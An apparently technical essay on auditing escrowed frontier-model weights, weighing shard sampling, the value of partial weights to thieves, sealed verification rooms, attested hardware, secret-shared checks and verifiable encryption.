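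Redundant coding makes large samples more dangerous, because auditors can restore the whole file once they have seen any 10,000 of the 20,000 coded shards. With a fresh 4.6% sample each time, they would reach that number at the fifteenth audit. With ten shards each time, they would need nearly 1,400 audits. A depositor who uses the coding should therefore insist on the small samples it makes possible.

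Auditors could instead reopen the same 460 shards every year. This would disclose nothing new and would show that the key holders can still produce those 460 keys, but the other 9,540 shards would remain unexamined. Everyone would also know which keys the next audit needs, and careless or dishonest key holders could lose all the others without anyone noticing.

Opening most of the shards early makes more sense. The Merkle root fixes the contents on the first day, so a sample drawn next year tests the same contents as one drawn now. If the parties agree that auditors may see at most 5% of the model over the life of a deposit, they could open 400 shards immediately and keep 100 in reserve. Opening 400 would reveal a depositor with 100 bad shards about 98% of the time, years earlier than a series of small audits would. The reserve is for testing the keys, which can become faulty whenever the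 key holders renew their shares. Once the reserve is used up, a depositor could hand out bad key shares knowing that nobody will test them.

### What part of a model is worth

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) studied whether measuring a chip's power consumption can reveal the weights of the model running on it. In the largest of their three models, the later layers proved too hard to recover, so they tested how useful the earlier ones were alone. They kept the recovered layers, reset the rest and trained the resulting model. The more layers they had recovered, the less training data they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy.

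Qaiss and colleagues also used the partial copies to design slightly altered images that the original model would misclassify. These attacks worked more often when the copy contained more of the original's layers. A leak can therefore endanger the live service even if nobody builds a rival.

All three models classify small images. The largest has about 11 million weights, about 45,000 times fewer than the 500-billion-weight model in the escrow example. Qaiss and colleagues also simulated the power measurements without noise. With realistic noise, even the first layer of a model took more than ten million measurements. Noise hinders thieves who have to measure power, but it doesn't protect a depositor, because auditors receive the exact weights.

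Other evidence comes from models that run partly inside a protected processor and partly outside it, where an attacker can read the weights. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) tested several such arrangements on image classifiers. The attacker put the exposed weights into a public model of the same design and trained it on the private model's answers. For one classifier, a copy made without the private weights got 15% of the test images right, and a copy made with all of them got 82%. When the owner hid a random fifth of the layers, the copy still got 79%.

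Exposing even a small part of a model can evidently help an attacker. To remove the attacker's advantage completely, the owner had to hide 82–95% of the computation on average, depending on which parts it chose. When the layers were chosen at random, hiding 90% of them was not enough in ten of twelve cases. Hiding all of them was enough, but the tests covered nothing in between.

*SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020), an earlier study, found much less value in the exposed weights. A copy made without any private weights reached 75% accuracy, compared with 94% for the original. When the owner hid the largest 20% of the weights in each layer, the copy reached 80%, and when the owner hid 40% or more, the exposed weights made almost no difference. The attackers evidently did quite well with their own training data, which may explain the disagreement, since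 partial weights should help most when data are scarce. A rival developer with plenty of data and chips might then save only a small part of its costs, while an attacker without those resources could not finish the copy.

The tests in *No Privacy Left Outside* also gave the attacker a public model of the same design to fill the gaps. This is realistic when a company has adapted an open model. *MirageNet* (2026) adds that if the private weights resemble the public ones, attackers can recover weights that the owner has disguised. A frontier model trained from scratch has no public counterpart, so an attacker would have to fill the gaps with random numbers and train them.

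A rival can also copy a model without stealing its weights. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe how attackers train their own model on a commercial model's answers. They consider it impractical to recover all the weights of a model that has billions, but warn that recovering a few key components could give a competitor an advantage. Shards decrypted in an audit matter only if they reveal more than a rival can already learn through the live service.

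### Missing layers and mismatched layers

For language models, the closest evidence comes from attempts to make them smaller. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from models with up to 8 billion weights, then trained what was left on answers from the complete model. Auditors could collect similar training data from the live service if its terms allowed it.

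One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, recovered about 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice tests but only 63% of its performance on tasks where it had to write out a solution. After training only on school mathematics, it solved 51.5% of the problems in a test, up from 0.9% just after the removal but still short of the complete model's 79.3%. Shrestha and colleagues traced part of the loss to basic skills such as simple arithmetic and closing brackets in code, which removing a single layer could damage badly.

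One published model has half of Llama's layers, and its developers trained it on about 94 billion further tokens. It solved 23.9% of the mathematics problems, roughly half of Llama's score.

A thief who has three quarters of a model intact therefore still lacks much of what makes it valuable. But Shrestha and colleagues deliberately used little computing power, a single GPU in most experiments, and do not claim that full recovery is impossible. They also did not add new layers where others were missing, as a thief could. A state or a large company would probably recover more than they did.

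Long and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the thief has every layer but the layers do not fit together. In a model with about a billion weights, they changed the coordinates in which neighbouring layers pass numbers to each other, randomly and differently at each boundary. Before retraining, the reassembled model was no better than an untrained one, with a perplexity above 60,000. Training it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computing needed to reach that level from scratch.

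Long and colleagues consider that cost out of reach even for medium-sized groups of attackers. This may be true of internet volunteers, but a rival developer or a state could afford it, and saving up to 40% of the cost of a frontier model would be worth a great deal. However, collecting that much material would take several thousand opened shards, and 20 was a modest target.

The experiment also bears on deposits that the developer updates with new versions, because auditors who sample each version collect pieces of several models. If the developer trains every version from scratch, the pieces do not fit together and are probably much less useful than the same volume from one model. If each version is a light revision of the last, the pieces will fit together fairly well, and the developer should add up the samples as if they came from a single deposit.

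### Scattered shards and whole layers

Most of these studies exposed whole layers, while an audit exposes random stretches of the file. Suppose a model with 10,000 shards has 100 layers, each filling 100 shards. A 4.6% sample contains an average of 4.6 shards from each layer. Even after twenty audits, when auditors have seen 61% of the model, the chance that they have all of any particular layer is about 3 in 10^22. They would need to see about 95% of the shards to have a 45% chance of holding at least one complete layer.

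Scattered shards also break up the neurons inside a layer. The weights leading into a neuron typically fill one row of a matrix, and the weights leading out of it fill a column of the next. If the file stores matrices row by row, a shard contains thousands of complete rows, but each column is spread over all the shards of its matrix. *Initializing Models with Larger Ones* (2023), which describes starting a small model with weights picked from a larger one, suggests that this matters. Different ways of picking the weights worked about equally well if they used the same positions throughout, which keeps neurons complete in a way that a random sample of shards would not.

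There is some evidence against this reasoning. *No Privacy Left Outside* tested an arrangement that hid the largest weights in each layer and exposed the rest, so the attacker saw scattered weights and hardly any complete neurons. The owner still had to hide about 91% of the computation on average to remove the attacker's advantage, about as much as when hiding whole layers. But the attacker could fill in the hidden weights from a public model, which would be much harder with a frontier model.

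Mixture-of-experts models are a more worrying exception because their experts can be smaller than a shard, so one opened shard may contain a complete expert. An expert is of little use without the router and the layers around it, but a rival might still learn something from it. Shards of 10 MB would split most experts of that size into several pieces.

Random shards are probably less useful to a rival than the same volume of weights in whole layers. No study has measured this for a frontier model, and the experiments on small image classifiers can't be used to estimate it. Researchers could test it by giving a team random shards of an open model and measuring how much computing the shards save in training an equivalent. For example, a leak that saved 1% of a $300 million training run would be worth $3 million to a rival willing to copy the architecture.

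### Reading rooms and deleted copies

According to *A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models* (2022), some data companies, such as Battlefin and Otonomo, let buyers work with real data in a controlled environment but not download or copy it. Free samples are far more common, probably because they are simpler and most data are less sensitive than a frontier model's weights.

An escrow could have a similar reading room, containing a computer that has no network connection and may not be removed. A program on the computer decrypts each shard, computes the hashes and displays "match" or "no match", so nobody needs to look at the weights. It can also run simple tests for random bytes and report only the result. If the room works as intended, auditors leave with a list of results and no weights, however many audits they carry out.

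The keys need as much protection as the shards. The ciphertexts are in ordinary storage, so anyone who leaves the room with a key can decrypt the matching shard elsewhere. A sample of 460 shards takes up 46 GB, but its keys take up less than 15 kilobytes and would fit on about ten printed pages. The key holders should therefore send their shares directly to the computer in the room, encrypted so that only that computer can read them.

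If the depositor supplies the computer in a reading room, it could run a rigged program that displays "match" for every shard. If the auditors supply it, they could hide a copy of the weights in it. One compromise is for the auditors to bring the computer and leave it for the depositor to destroy. Both sides could inspect the program first, and the auditors could test that it rejects a few deliberately altered shards. This test would catch a program that accepts everything, but not one that rejects fake shards unless they carry a secret mark.

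Even without a reading room, the agreement can require auditors to delete the decrypted shards and their keys. This protects against later theft from honest auditors but does little against dishonest ones. Nobody can prove that no copy remains, so the depositor should count every opened shard as permanently disclosed. Auditors need to keep the ciphertext of any shard that failed, because otherwise a cheating depositor could dispute the result after the evidence was gone.

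Neither rule protects the model's design very well. An auditor who sees the weights or the table of tensors can remember the width, the number of layers and the number of experts without copying anything. To keep these secret, the computer would also have to handle the table and show people only the audit's result.

### Smaller shards and changed coordinates

Smaller shards give auditors less to read, but they make it easier to change a few scattered weights undetected. They also break up experts and other useful units. But 300 small shards from across the file can reveal as much of the design as 300 large ones, because each may come from a different tensor. Shrinking the shards therefore does more to protect against copying than to hide the architecture.

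A developer could also use Long and colleagues' method to stop auditors from combining pieces of successive versions. Before each release, the developer would randomly change the coordinates between layers without changing the model's answers, apart from rounding. Long and colleagues made 10,000 such changes to two small models, and at 32-bit precision the perplexity changed by less than 0.01. Running the model with their method took about 10% more GPU memory. The developer would have to serve the changed weights as well as deposit them, or the hashes would no longer match the live model.

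This protection does nothing against repeated audits of the same version, because all the shards of one deposit still have to fit together. Auditors who opened the same part of two similar versions might also work out the change and reverse it. The protection would slightly help a cheat, because auditors could no longer compare a new shard directly with its predecessor to check whether it looked like a revision of the same model. And if a shard turned out to be bad in an emergency, the states could not simply replace it with the old one.

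### Exempting the most valuable shards

If a few parts of a model hold most of its value, the depositor may ask auditors never to open those parts. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that value can be very concentrated. In a small image classifier, hiding about 8% of the weights protected the model about as well as hiding all of them. These were the weights that mattered most for the model's decisions and differed most from a public model of the same design. Hiding four late layers that together held more than 85% of the weights failed to protect the model. The paper left large language models to future work.

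If auditors exempted the 800 valuable shards out of 10,000 from decryption, the depositor could fill all 800 with zeros and still pass every sampled audit. Those would also be the shards that distinguish the model from what anyone can download. The auditors would have to rely on the depositor to say which shards are valuable, and it could list the ones it had spoiled.

Sampling shards at a low rate is much safer than exempting them completely. If each of the 800 shards has a 1% chance of being sampled, the auditors open about eight, and a depositor who has filled all 800 with junk gets caught 99.97% of the time. The chance of getting caught falls to 63% for a depositor who has spoiled 100 shards and to 1% for one who has spoiled a single shard. A check that reveals no plaintext could cover the shards the auditors don't open.

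Exempting some shards completely from inspection is more reasonable when the file is coded redundantly. Suppose the depositor has coded the file correctly into 20,000 shards and auditors may not open 800 of them. A dishonest depositor could spoil those 800 without being caught, but they can be restored from the other shards. To make the file unrecoverable, the depositor must also spoil at least 9,201 of the 19,200 shards that auditors may open. Auditors have a 99.9% chance of catching this by opening eleven shards, compared with ten if there were no exemption. Even so, an exemption is safe only if outside evidence ties the coded root to the reference model.

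The shards that would do the most damage if altered are not necessarily the ones a thief would most want. Sun and colleagues found that several parts of their classifier were important to its accuracy but hardly worth hiding, for instance because the public model had very similar parts. If this also holds for language models, a developer might let auditors decrypt the shards containing the super experts at every audit without giving much away.

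Exempting the tokenizer, the configuration and the table of tensors from decryption would keep the design secret, and because they fill only a few shards, auditors could still sample almost all of the deposit. But a single wrong entry in the exempted files could then make the deposit unusable without the auditors noticing, unless they can rely on a test run in a sealed facility.

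## Checking shards without showing them to the auditors

To audit 460 shards, the auditors read 46 GB of the model, although the results, a "match" or "no match" for each shard, would fit into 58 bytes. They need the plaintext only because they don't trust anyone else's machine to do the comparison. If both sides trusted the comparison, the auditors could check all 10,000 shards and learn nothing about the weights.

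Four methods come close to checking shards without showing them to the auditors. A sealed device can compare the shards with their commitments, or the key holders can do so jointly on data that none of them can read. The depositor can prove mathematically that each ciphertext contains the committed weights, or mix random data into the shards so that opening a limited number reveals nothing about the weights.

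### Three computers in a sealed room

The weak point of the reading room was the computer, since whichever side supplied it could rig it. Cankaya's design avoids this problem by using several computers. It appears in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about rival states that check each other's data centres under an AI treaty, but the design would also suit an escrow.

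At least three computers, with separate supply chains and software, receive the same inputs. The inspected state trusts one, the inspecting state trusts another, and a third party trusts the third. A result leaves the room only if their results all match. In an escrow, each computer would decrypt every shard, hash it and check its path to the Merkle root. If the depositor had rigged its computer to report "match" every time, the auditors' computer would report a mismatch at the first bad shard.

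Someone might also use the auditors' computer to smuggle weights out, and much of the design is meant to prevent this. Data travels over optical fibre, through parts so simple that both sides can inspect them. A splitter that copies a signal can be just two strands of glass fused together, and a data diode lets light pass in only one direction. Everything the auditors' computer sends goes through a relay the depositor controls. The relay converts the light into an electrical signal and back again with new timing, which removes anything hidden in the light itself or in the pauses. A copy of the relay's output returns to the auditors' computer, which checks that the relay has not changed the message.

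Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya considers mutual trust in chips borderline impossible between rival nations. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only how trace impurities are distributed in the silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

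Each side still has to trust its own computer, so the trusted part should be as small as possible. In Cankaya's design, a fast but untrusted machine does the heavy calculation and a small trusted device compares the result with the claim. The fast machine never receives the claimed result, so it can't just repeat it. Withholding the claim would not work for shard hashes, because they are kept next to the ciphertexts and a rigged machine could have stored all of them in advance. But hashing and decryption are simple enough for the trusted device to do itself. At 10 gigabits per second, it would process 1 TB in 800 seconds.

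The auditors' computer can still leak one bit to the people outside by deliberately giving a wrong answer and so causing a disagreement. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree on a maximum rate of such faults and investigate if it is exceeded. An escrow has to be especially strict because the computers hold the keys, and a 256-bit key opens 100 MB of weights. If the room reported on each shard separately, each fault could leak about 13 bits through the choice of which of the 10,000 shards to get wrong, and about 20 faults would reveal a key. Reporting a single result for the whole deposit reduces the leak to one bit per fault. Such leaks are another reason not to derive all the shard keys from one master secret.

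The room might need only three server racks, but guards would have to watch it and inspectors would have to check the fibre. Nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya published the draft to attract criticism. It lists open problems, such as how the computers could raise an alarm that a hostile state cannot suppress.

Cankaya's sealed room also works on random samples, but only because it has to repeat AI calculations, and repeating all of them would take too much computing. An escrow only has to decrypt and hash, so it can check every shard.

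### Keys that go only to approved hardware

A protected processor that proves which program it is running before it receives any keys is a cheaper version of the sealed room. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a recent attempt to standardise this, the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE. The manifest is for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own servers. It keeps the weights encrypted until those servers meet the developer's conditions.

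The exchange goes like this:

1. The protected program asks a key broker for a random challenge that is valid only once.
2. The processor signs a statement that contains the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a fresh key for receiving messages. If the conditions require it, the GPU provides evidence too.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, and makes sure that nobody has revoked them and that the statement is new.
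4. If everything is in order, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only this program can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

In an escrow, the key holders could act as the broker. Each would check the statement and then send its shares to a short program that hashes the shards and reports whether they all match. Both sides could read the program beforehand, and it could run on an ordinary rented server.

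OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds, but the public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests that come with it also use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. As Pogorelec points out, passing them confirms only that the code's logic works.

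As with an attested server, this method is secure only if nobody has extracted the signing key from the chip, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved that problem. With a stolen signing key, a dishonest depositor could sign "all shards match" without checking anything, and a dishonest auditor could pose as the approved program, collect all 10,000 keys and read the whole model. An ordinary audit of 460 shards can reveal only those shards, so the parties should use this method for all the keys only if they are confident in the chips.

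### Joint computation by the key holders

The key holders can also check the weights without special hardware if they hold shares of the weights themselves. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system for auditing machine learning on data that is secret-shared among several computers. Arc can test whether the shared values match an earlier commitment without anyone reassembling them.

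Arc treats the values as coefficients of a polynomial. Suppose a shard consists of the weights 3, 5 and 2, with arithmetic modulo 11. The depositor commits to the polynomial 3x + 5x² + 2x³. It also splits each weight into two random-looking numbers that add up to the weight modulo 11. Holder A gets 8, 1 and 9, and holder B gets 6, 4 and 4. Later, the holders jointly draw a random point, say x = 2. Holder A computes 8·2 + 1·4 + 9·8 = 92, which is 4 modulo 11, and holder B gets 5 in the same way. Their results add up to 9. The depositor then proves that the committed polynomial also equals 9 at x = 2. If the holders' numbers had encoded a middle weight of 6 instead of 5, their results would have added up to 2, which doesn't match the commitment.

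Two different polynomials can agree at a few points, but a real system draws from about 10^76 points. Even for a shard of 50 million weights, the chance of drawing a point where a false shard agrees with the commitment is negligible. The check therefore detects a single altered weight as reliably as a shard in which every weight is wrong.

The published value, 9, reveals a little about the weights because it gives one equation that they satisfy. The depositor therefore commits to a random number beforehand, shares it in the same way and has the holders add it to the result. The sum then looks random to everyone, and the depositor proves that it is the value of the masked polynomial, instead of proving the value of the original one.

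The check is fast because the holders compute almost everything on their own machines, whereas recomputing an ordinary hash on shared data takes many rounds of messages between them. In the largest test by Lycklama and colleagues, jointly training a language model with 85 million weights took 5.4 days on a fast local network. Checking the inputs and committing to the result added 11 minutes with Arc and 1.1 days with the SHA-3 hash function. These times are for computers that follow the protocol, and protecting against cheating takes longer.

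Arc's checks took up to a few minutes for a single use of the finished model. A model with 500 billion weights is about 5,900 times larger, so three minutes would become roughly 12 days if the time grew in proportion. An escrow could probably be faster. Between 35% and 66% of Arc's overhead came from converting shares from one number system to another, which the depositor could avoid by using the right system from the start. Packing 15 two-byte weights into each of the large numbers Arc works with could also save time.

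Storage is a bigger change. In the escrow described so far, each key holder has 320 kilobytes of key shares. With Arc, each would instead need shares of the weights, which take up about as much space as the model even with tight packing, so five key holders would store more than 5 TB in total. In return, the escrow would no longer need encrypted shards or shard keys, so nobody could mix up the keys. Keeping the encrypted shards and decrypting them jointly would be much slower, because ciphers, like hash functions, are awkward to compute on shared data.

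Arc's guarantees hold as long as at least one of the computing parties is honest, though many of the faster protocols need an honest majority. As with shared keys, the weights stay secret only if the key holders don't collude. A dishonest holder could make a sound deposit fail by altering its own shares. Arc therefore starts with a fast protocol and, if something goes wrong, switches to a slower one that can identify who caused the failure.

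The depositor must also take part in the check, because it has to produce a new proof for each random point. A depositor that refuses should fail the audit. But if the depositor has gone bankrupt, or its government has forbidden it to cooperate, the key holders can no longer check the deposit in this way. The best time for the check is therefore when they receive their shares.

### Proofs that a ciphertext contains the committed weights

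Verifiable encryption lets the depositor do nearly all the work once, at the start. Tas, Seres and colleagues (2024) developed a version for selling files, which they call fair data exchange. The buyer wants to know before paying that an encrypted file is the right one, and the seller wants the money before handing over the key. A blockchain ensures that the key and the payment change hands together. An escrow can use the encryption without the payment.

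For each shard, the depositor would publish a commitment to the content, the ciphertext, a value v that fixes the key, and a proof that this key decrypts the ciphertext to the committed content. Anyone can check the proof without the key. If the key holders later produce a key that matches v, it has to decrypt the ciphertext to the committed weights.

This also covers faulty shares. The value v is h^s, where s is the key and h is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Calculating v from s is easy, but today's computers cannot recover s from v. Verifiable secret sharing can use values of the same kind.

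The early version was far too slow for a large model. It hid the data in exponents, and whoever decrypted it had to find each exponent by trial and error. The seller therefore cut the file into very short pieces and proved that each piece was short enough to find this way. Generating the proofs for a 32 MiB file took 6,295 seconds, or about 0.8 seconds per 4 KiB.

A 2025 version needs far fewer proofs. The seller extends the file with a Reed–Solomon code, encrypts all the coded values, and proves that a random few of them are correct without revealing them to anyone. If the code doubles the file, 128 values are enough at the usual level of security, however long the file is. The code can repair the file even if a quarter of the coded values are false, so a cheat has to falsify more than that, and the chance that 128 random checks all miss the false values is about 1 in 10^16. The seller's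 software chooses which values to check by hashing the commitment and the ciphertext, so a cheat could change the ciphertext slightly and try again. An escrow could prevent this by choosing the values with the public beacon instead.

Generating the proof for 32 MiB now took 4.8 seconds, and checking it took about one second regardless of file size. The ciphertext was still at least ten times as long as the file. A variant hides each value by adding a hash of the key and the value's position, which cuts the extra length to less than half the file's length.

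Shortening the ciphertext makes the proof harder: with 10% redundancy instead of 100%, the seller has to prove 1,280 values instead of 128, because a cheating seller can ruin the file by falsifying fewer values. In *Efficient Fair Data Exchange without In-Circuit Public-Key Operations*, Kim, Kim and Oh (2026) moved the most expensive steps out of the proof. This cut the seller's total work for a 2 MiB file with about 10% redundancy from 179.6 seconds to 2.75 seconds.

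None of these tests came near the size of a frontier model. One terabyte is equal to 29,802 files of 32 MiB or 476,837 files of 2 MiB, which gives a rough estimate for a single machine:

| Version | Published time | Scaled up to 1 TB | Ciphertext for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 6,295 s for 32 MiB | 29,802 × 6,295 s ≈ 5.9 years | at least 10 TB |
| 2025, random subset | 4.8 s for 32 MiB | 29,802 × 4.8 s ≈ 40 hours | at least 10 TB |
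| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | 2.75 s for 2 MiB | 476,837 × 2.75 s ≈ 15 days | 1.1 TB |

The last row looks worse than the one above it partly because it counts all of the sender's work, while the other two count only the proofs. Its figure is probably also too high. The number of values to prove does not grow with the file, so a 100 MB shard should take much less than 48 times as long as a 2 MiB file. If each shard took no longer than the 2 MiB file, 10,000 shards would need 7.6 hours. One machine would probably take between 8 hours and 15 days. At $5 an hour, 15 days would cost about $1,800, and the depositor could spread the work over many machines. The auditors could check 10,000 proofs in less than three hours at one second each.

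One drawback is that the proofs refer to a polynomial commitment, as in Arc, and not to the SHA-256 hashes in the Merkle tree. Proving a SHA-256 hash without showing the data takes a lot of computation, since the function has to process about 1.6 million blocks for a 100 MB shard. The depositor should therefore publish polynomial commitments from the beginning, and any enclave that compares the deposit with the live model would have to compute them too. The other drawback is that these commitments, like Ethereum's, need a trusted setup.

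The second drawback is that a large quantum computer could calculate the key s from the published v and read the shard. Ciphertexts copied today could still be valuable when such a computer exists. The depositor could reduce this risk by giving the ciphertexts only to the key holders and auditors instead of putting them in ordinary storage.

### Openings that reveal nothing

The depositor can also let auditors decrypt shards in the usual way, but encode the deposit so that any set of shards up to a chosen size reveals nothing about the model. Arc's mask hides one published number by adding a random number to it. A code can use randomness to protect whole shards in the same way, using the mathematics of Shamir's key sharing.

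Suppose the data pieces are 10 and 2, again modulo 11. The depositor adds one random piece, say 6, and finds the polynomial of degree at most 2 that takes these three values at x = 1, 2 and 3. The depositor stores only the values at x = 4, 5, 6 and 7, which are 0, 6, 2 and 10. Any three of these determine the polynomial and so recover the data. But an auditor who opens only one, such as the 6 at x = 5, learns nothing about the data, because for every possible pair of data pieces, exactly one choice of the random piece gives a 6 there.

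The depositor could add 500 shards of random bytes to the 10,000 shards of weights and encode them all into 21,000 new shards. Any 10,500 of these restore the model, and any 500 reveal nothing about it, even to auditors who pool their samples. To make the model unrecoverable, a cheat would have to spoil at least 10,501 shards, and an audit that opens ten shards at random would catch this 99.9% of the time. The auditors could run 50 such audits before learning anything about the model. After that, each shard they opened would reveal at most one shard's worth of information. The deposit would take up 2.1 TB, compared with 2 TB for an ordinary doubled deposit, so this method adds by far the least overhead of the four.

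These openings test whether the ciphertext exists, whether the key holders can produce the right key, and whether the decrypted shard matches its hash, but they cannot test whether the deposit contains a model. A masked shard looks like random bytes whether the original file held real weights or zeros, so fingerprints and tests for plausible numbers are useless. No better code could fix this, because anything the auditors could learn about the content from 500 shards would be a leak.

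The auditors also need separate evidence that all the shards form a valid codeword. The check that Hall-Andersen and colleagues describe would work if each shard included an extra random number to mask the totals that the depositor publishes. An enclave that rebuilds the tree from the live model would also need the 500 random shards, or a short seed that generates them.

### Whether sampled decryption is still needed

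A complete check is much better than a sample at finding a few bad shards. A sample of 460 would usually miss a single bad shard, while a working sealed room would find it every time and disclose at most about one bit of information. Verifiable encryption with an error-correcting code would let the states repair the damage without knowing where it was. If the parties have either method and trust it, opening hundreds of shards in plaintext adds very little.

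Karapapas and colleagues object that fair data exchange gives the buyer no evidence of what the data are worth, so they want plaintext samples. This objection matters little for model weights, because the sealed room could run the few useful content tests on all 10,000 shards.

The better argument for sampling is that it depends on very little. The auditors need only a hash function, a decryption program and their own computer. A sealed room depends on guards, fibre and several computers that nobody has tampered with, and a protected processor depends on a signing key that nobody has extracted. Verifiable encryption depends on a trusted setup and on complicated new software, where a single mistake might let false proofs pass. When one of these alternatives fails, it may still report that everything matches.

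A small open sample can expose this kind of failure if the fraud is large. If the device reports that all shards match but half do not, ten openings will reveal the fraud 99.9% of the time. If only 1% are bad, ten openings will reveal it about 10% of the time. A cheat who has compromised the device must therefore still keep the number of bad shards low, and a correctly coded deposit can be recovered despite a small number of bad shards.

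Sampling also limits how much of the depositor's model a failure can expose. A device that checks 460 sampled shards receives only the keys to those shards, rather than every key. Parties who are unsure about their hardware could release only the sampled keys to a protected processor. The auditors see no weights if the processor is secure, and an attacker who has broken it can see no more than the auditors would in an ordinary audit.

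Finally, the key holders need to practise recovering keys and decrypting shards. A proof from the first day shows that the right key would open a shard, but not that the key holders still have their shares five years later, or that their staff know how to combine them. Key holders could prove that they still have their shares without revealing them, much as the sellers in Karapapas and colleagues' protocol prove that they know their keys. Recovering a few real keys and using them to decrypt real shards also tests the software and the staff. With masked shards, the key holders could rehearse this ten shards at a time without revealing any of the model.
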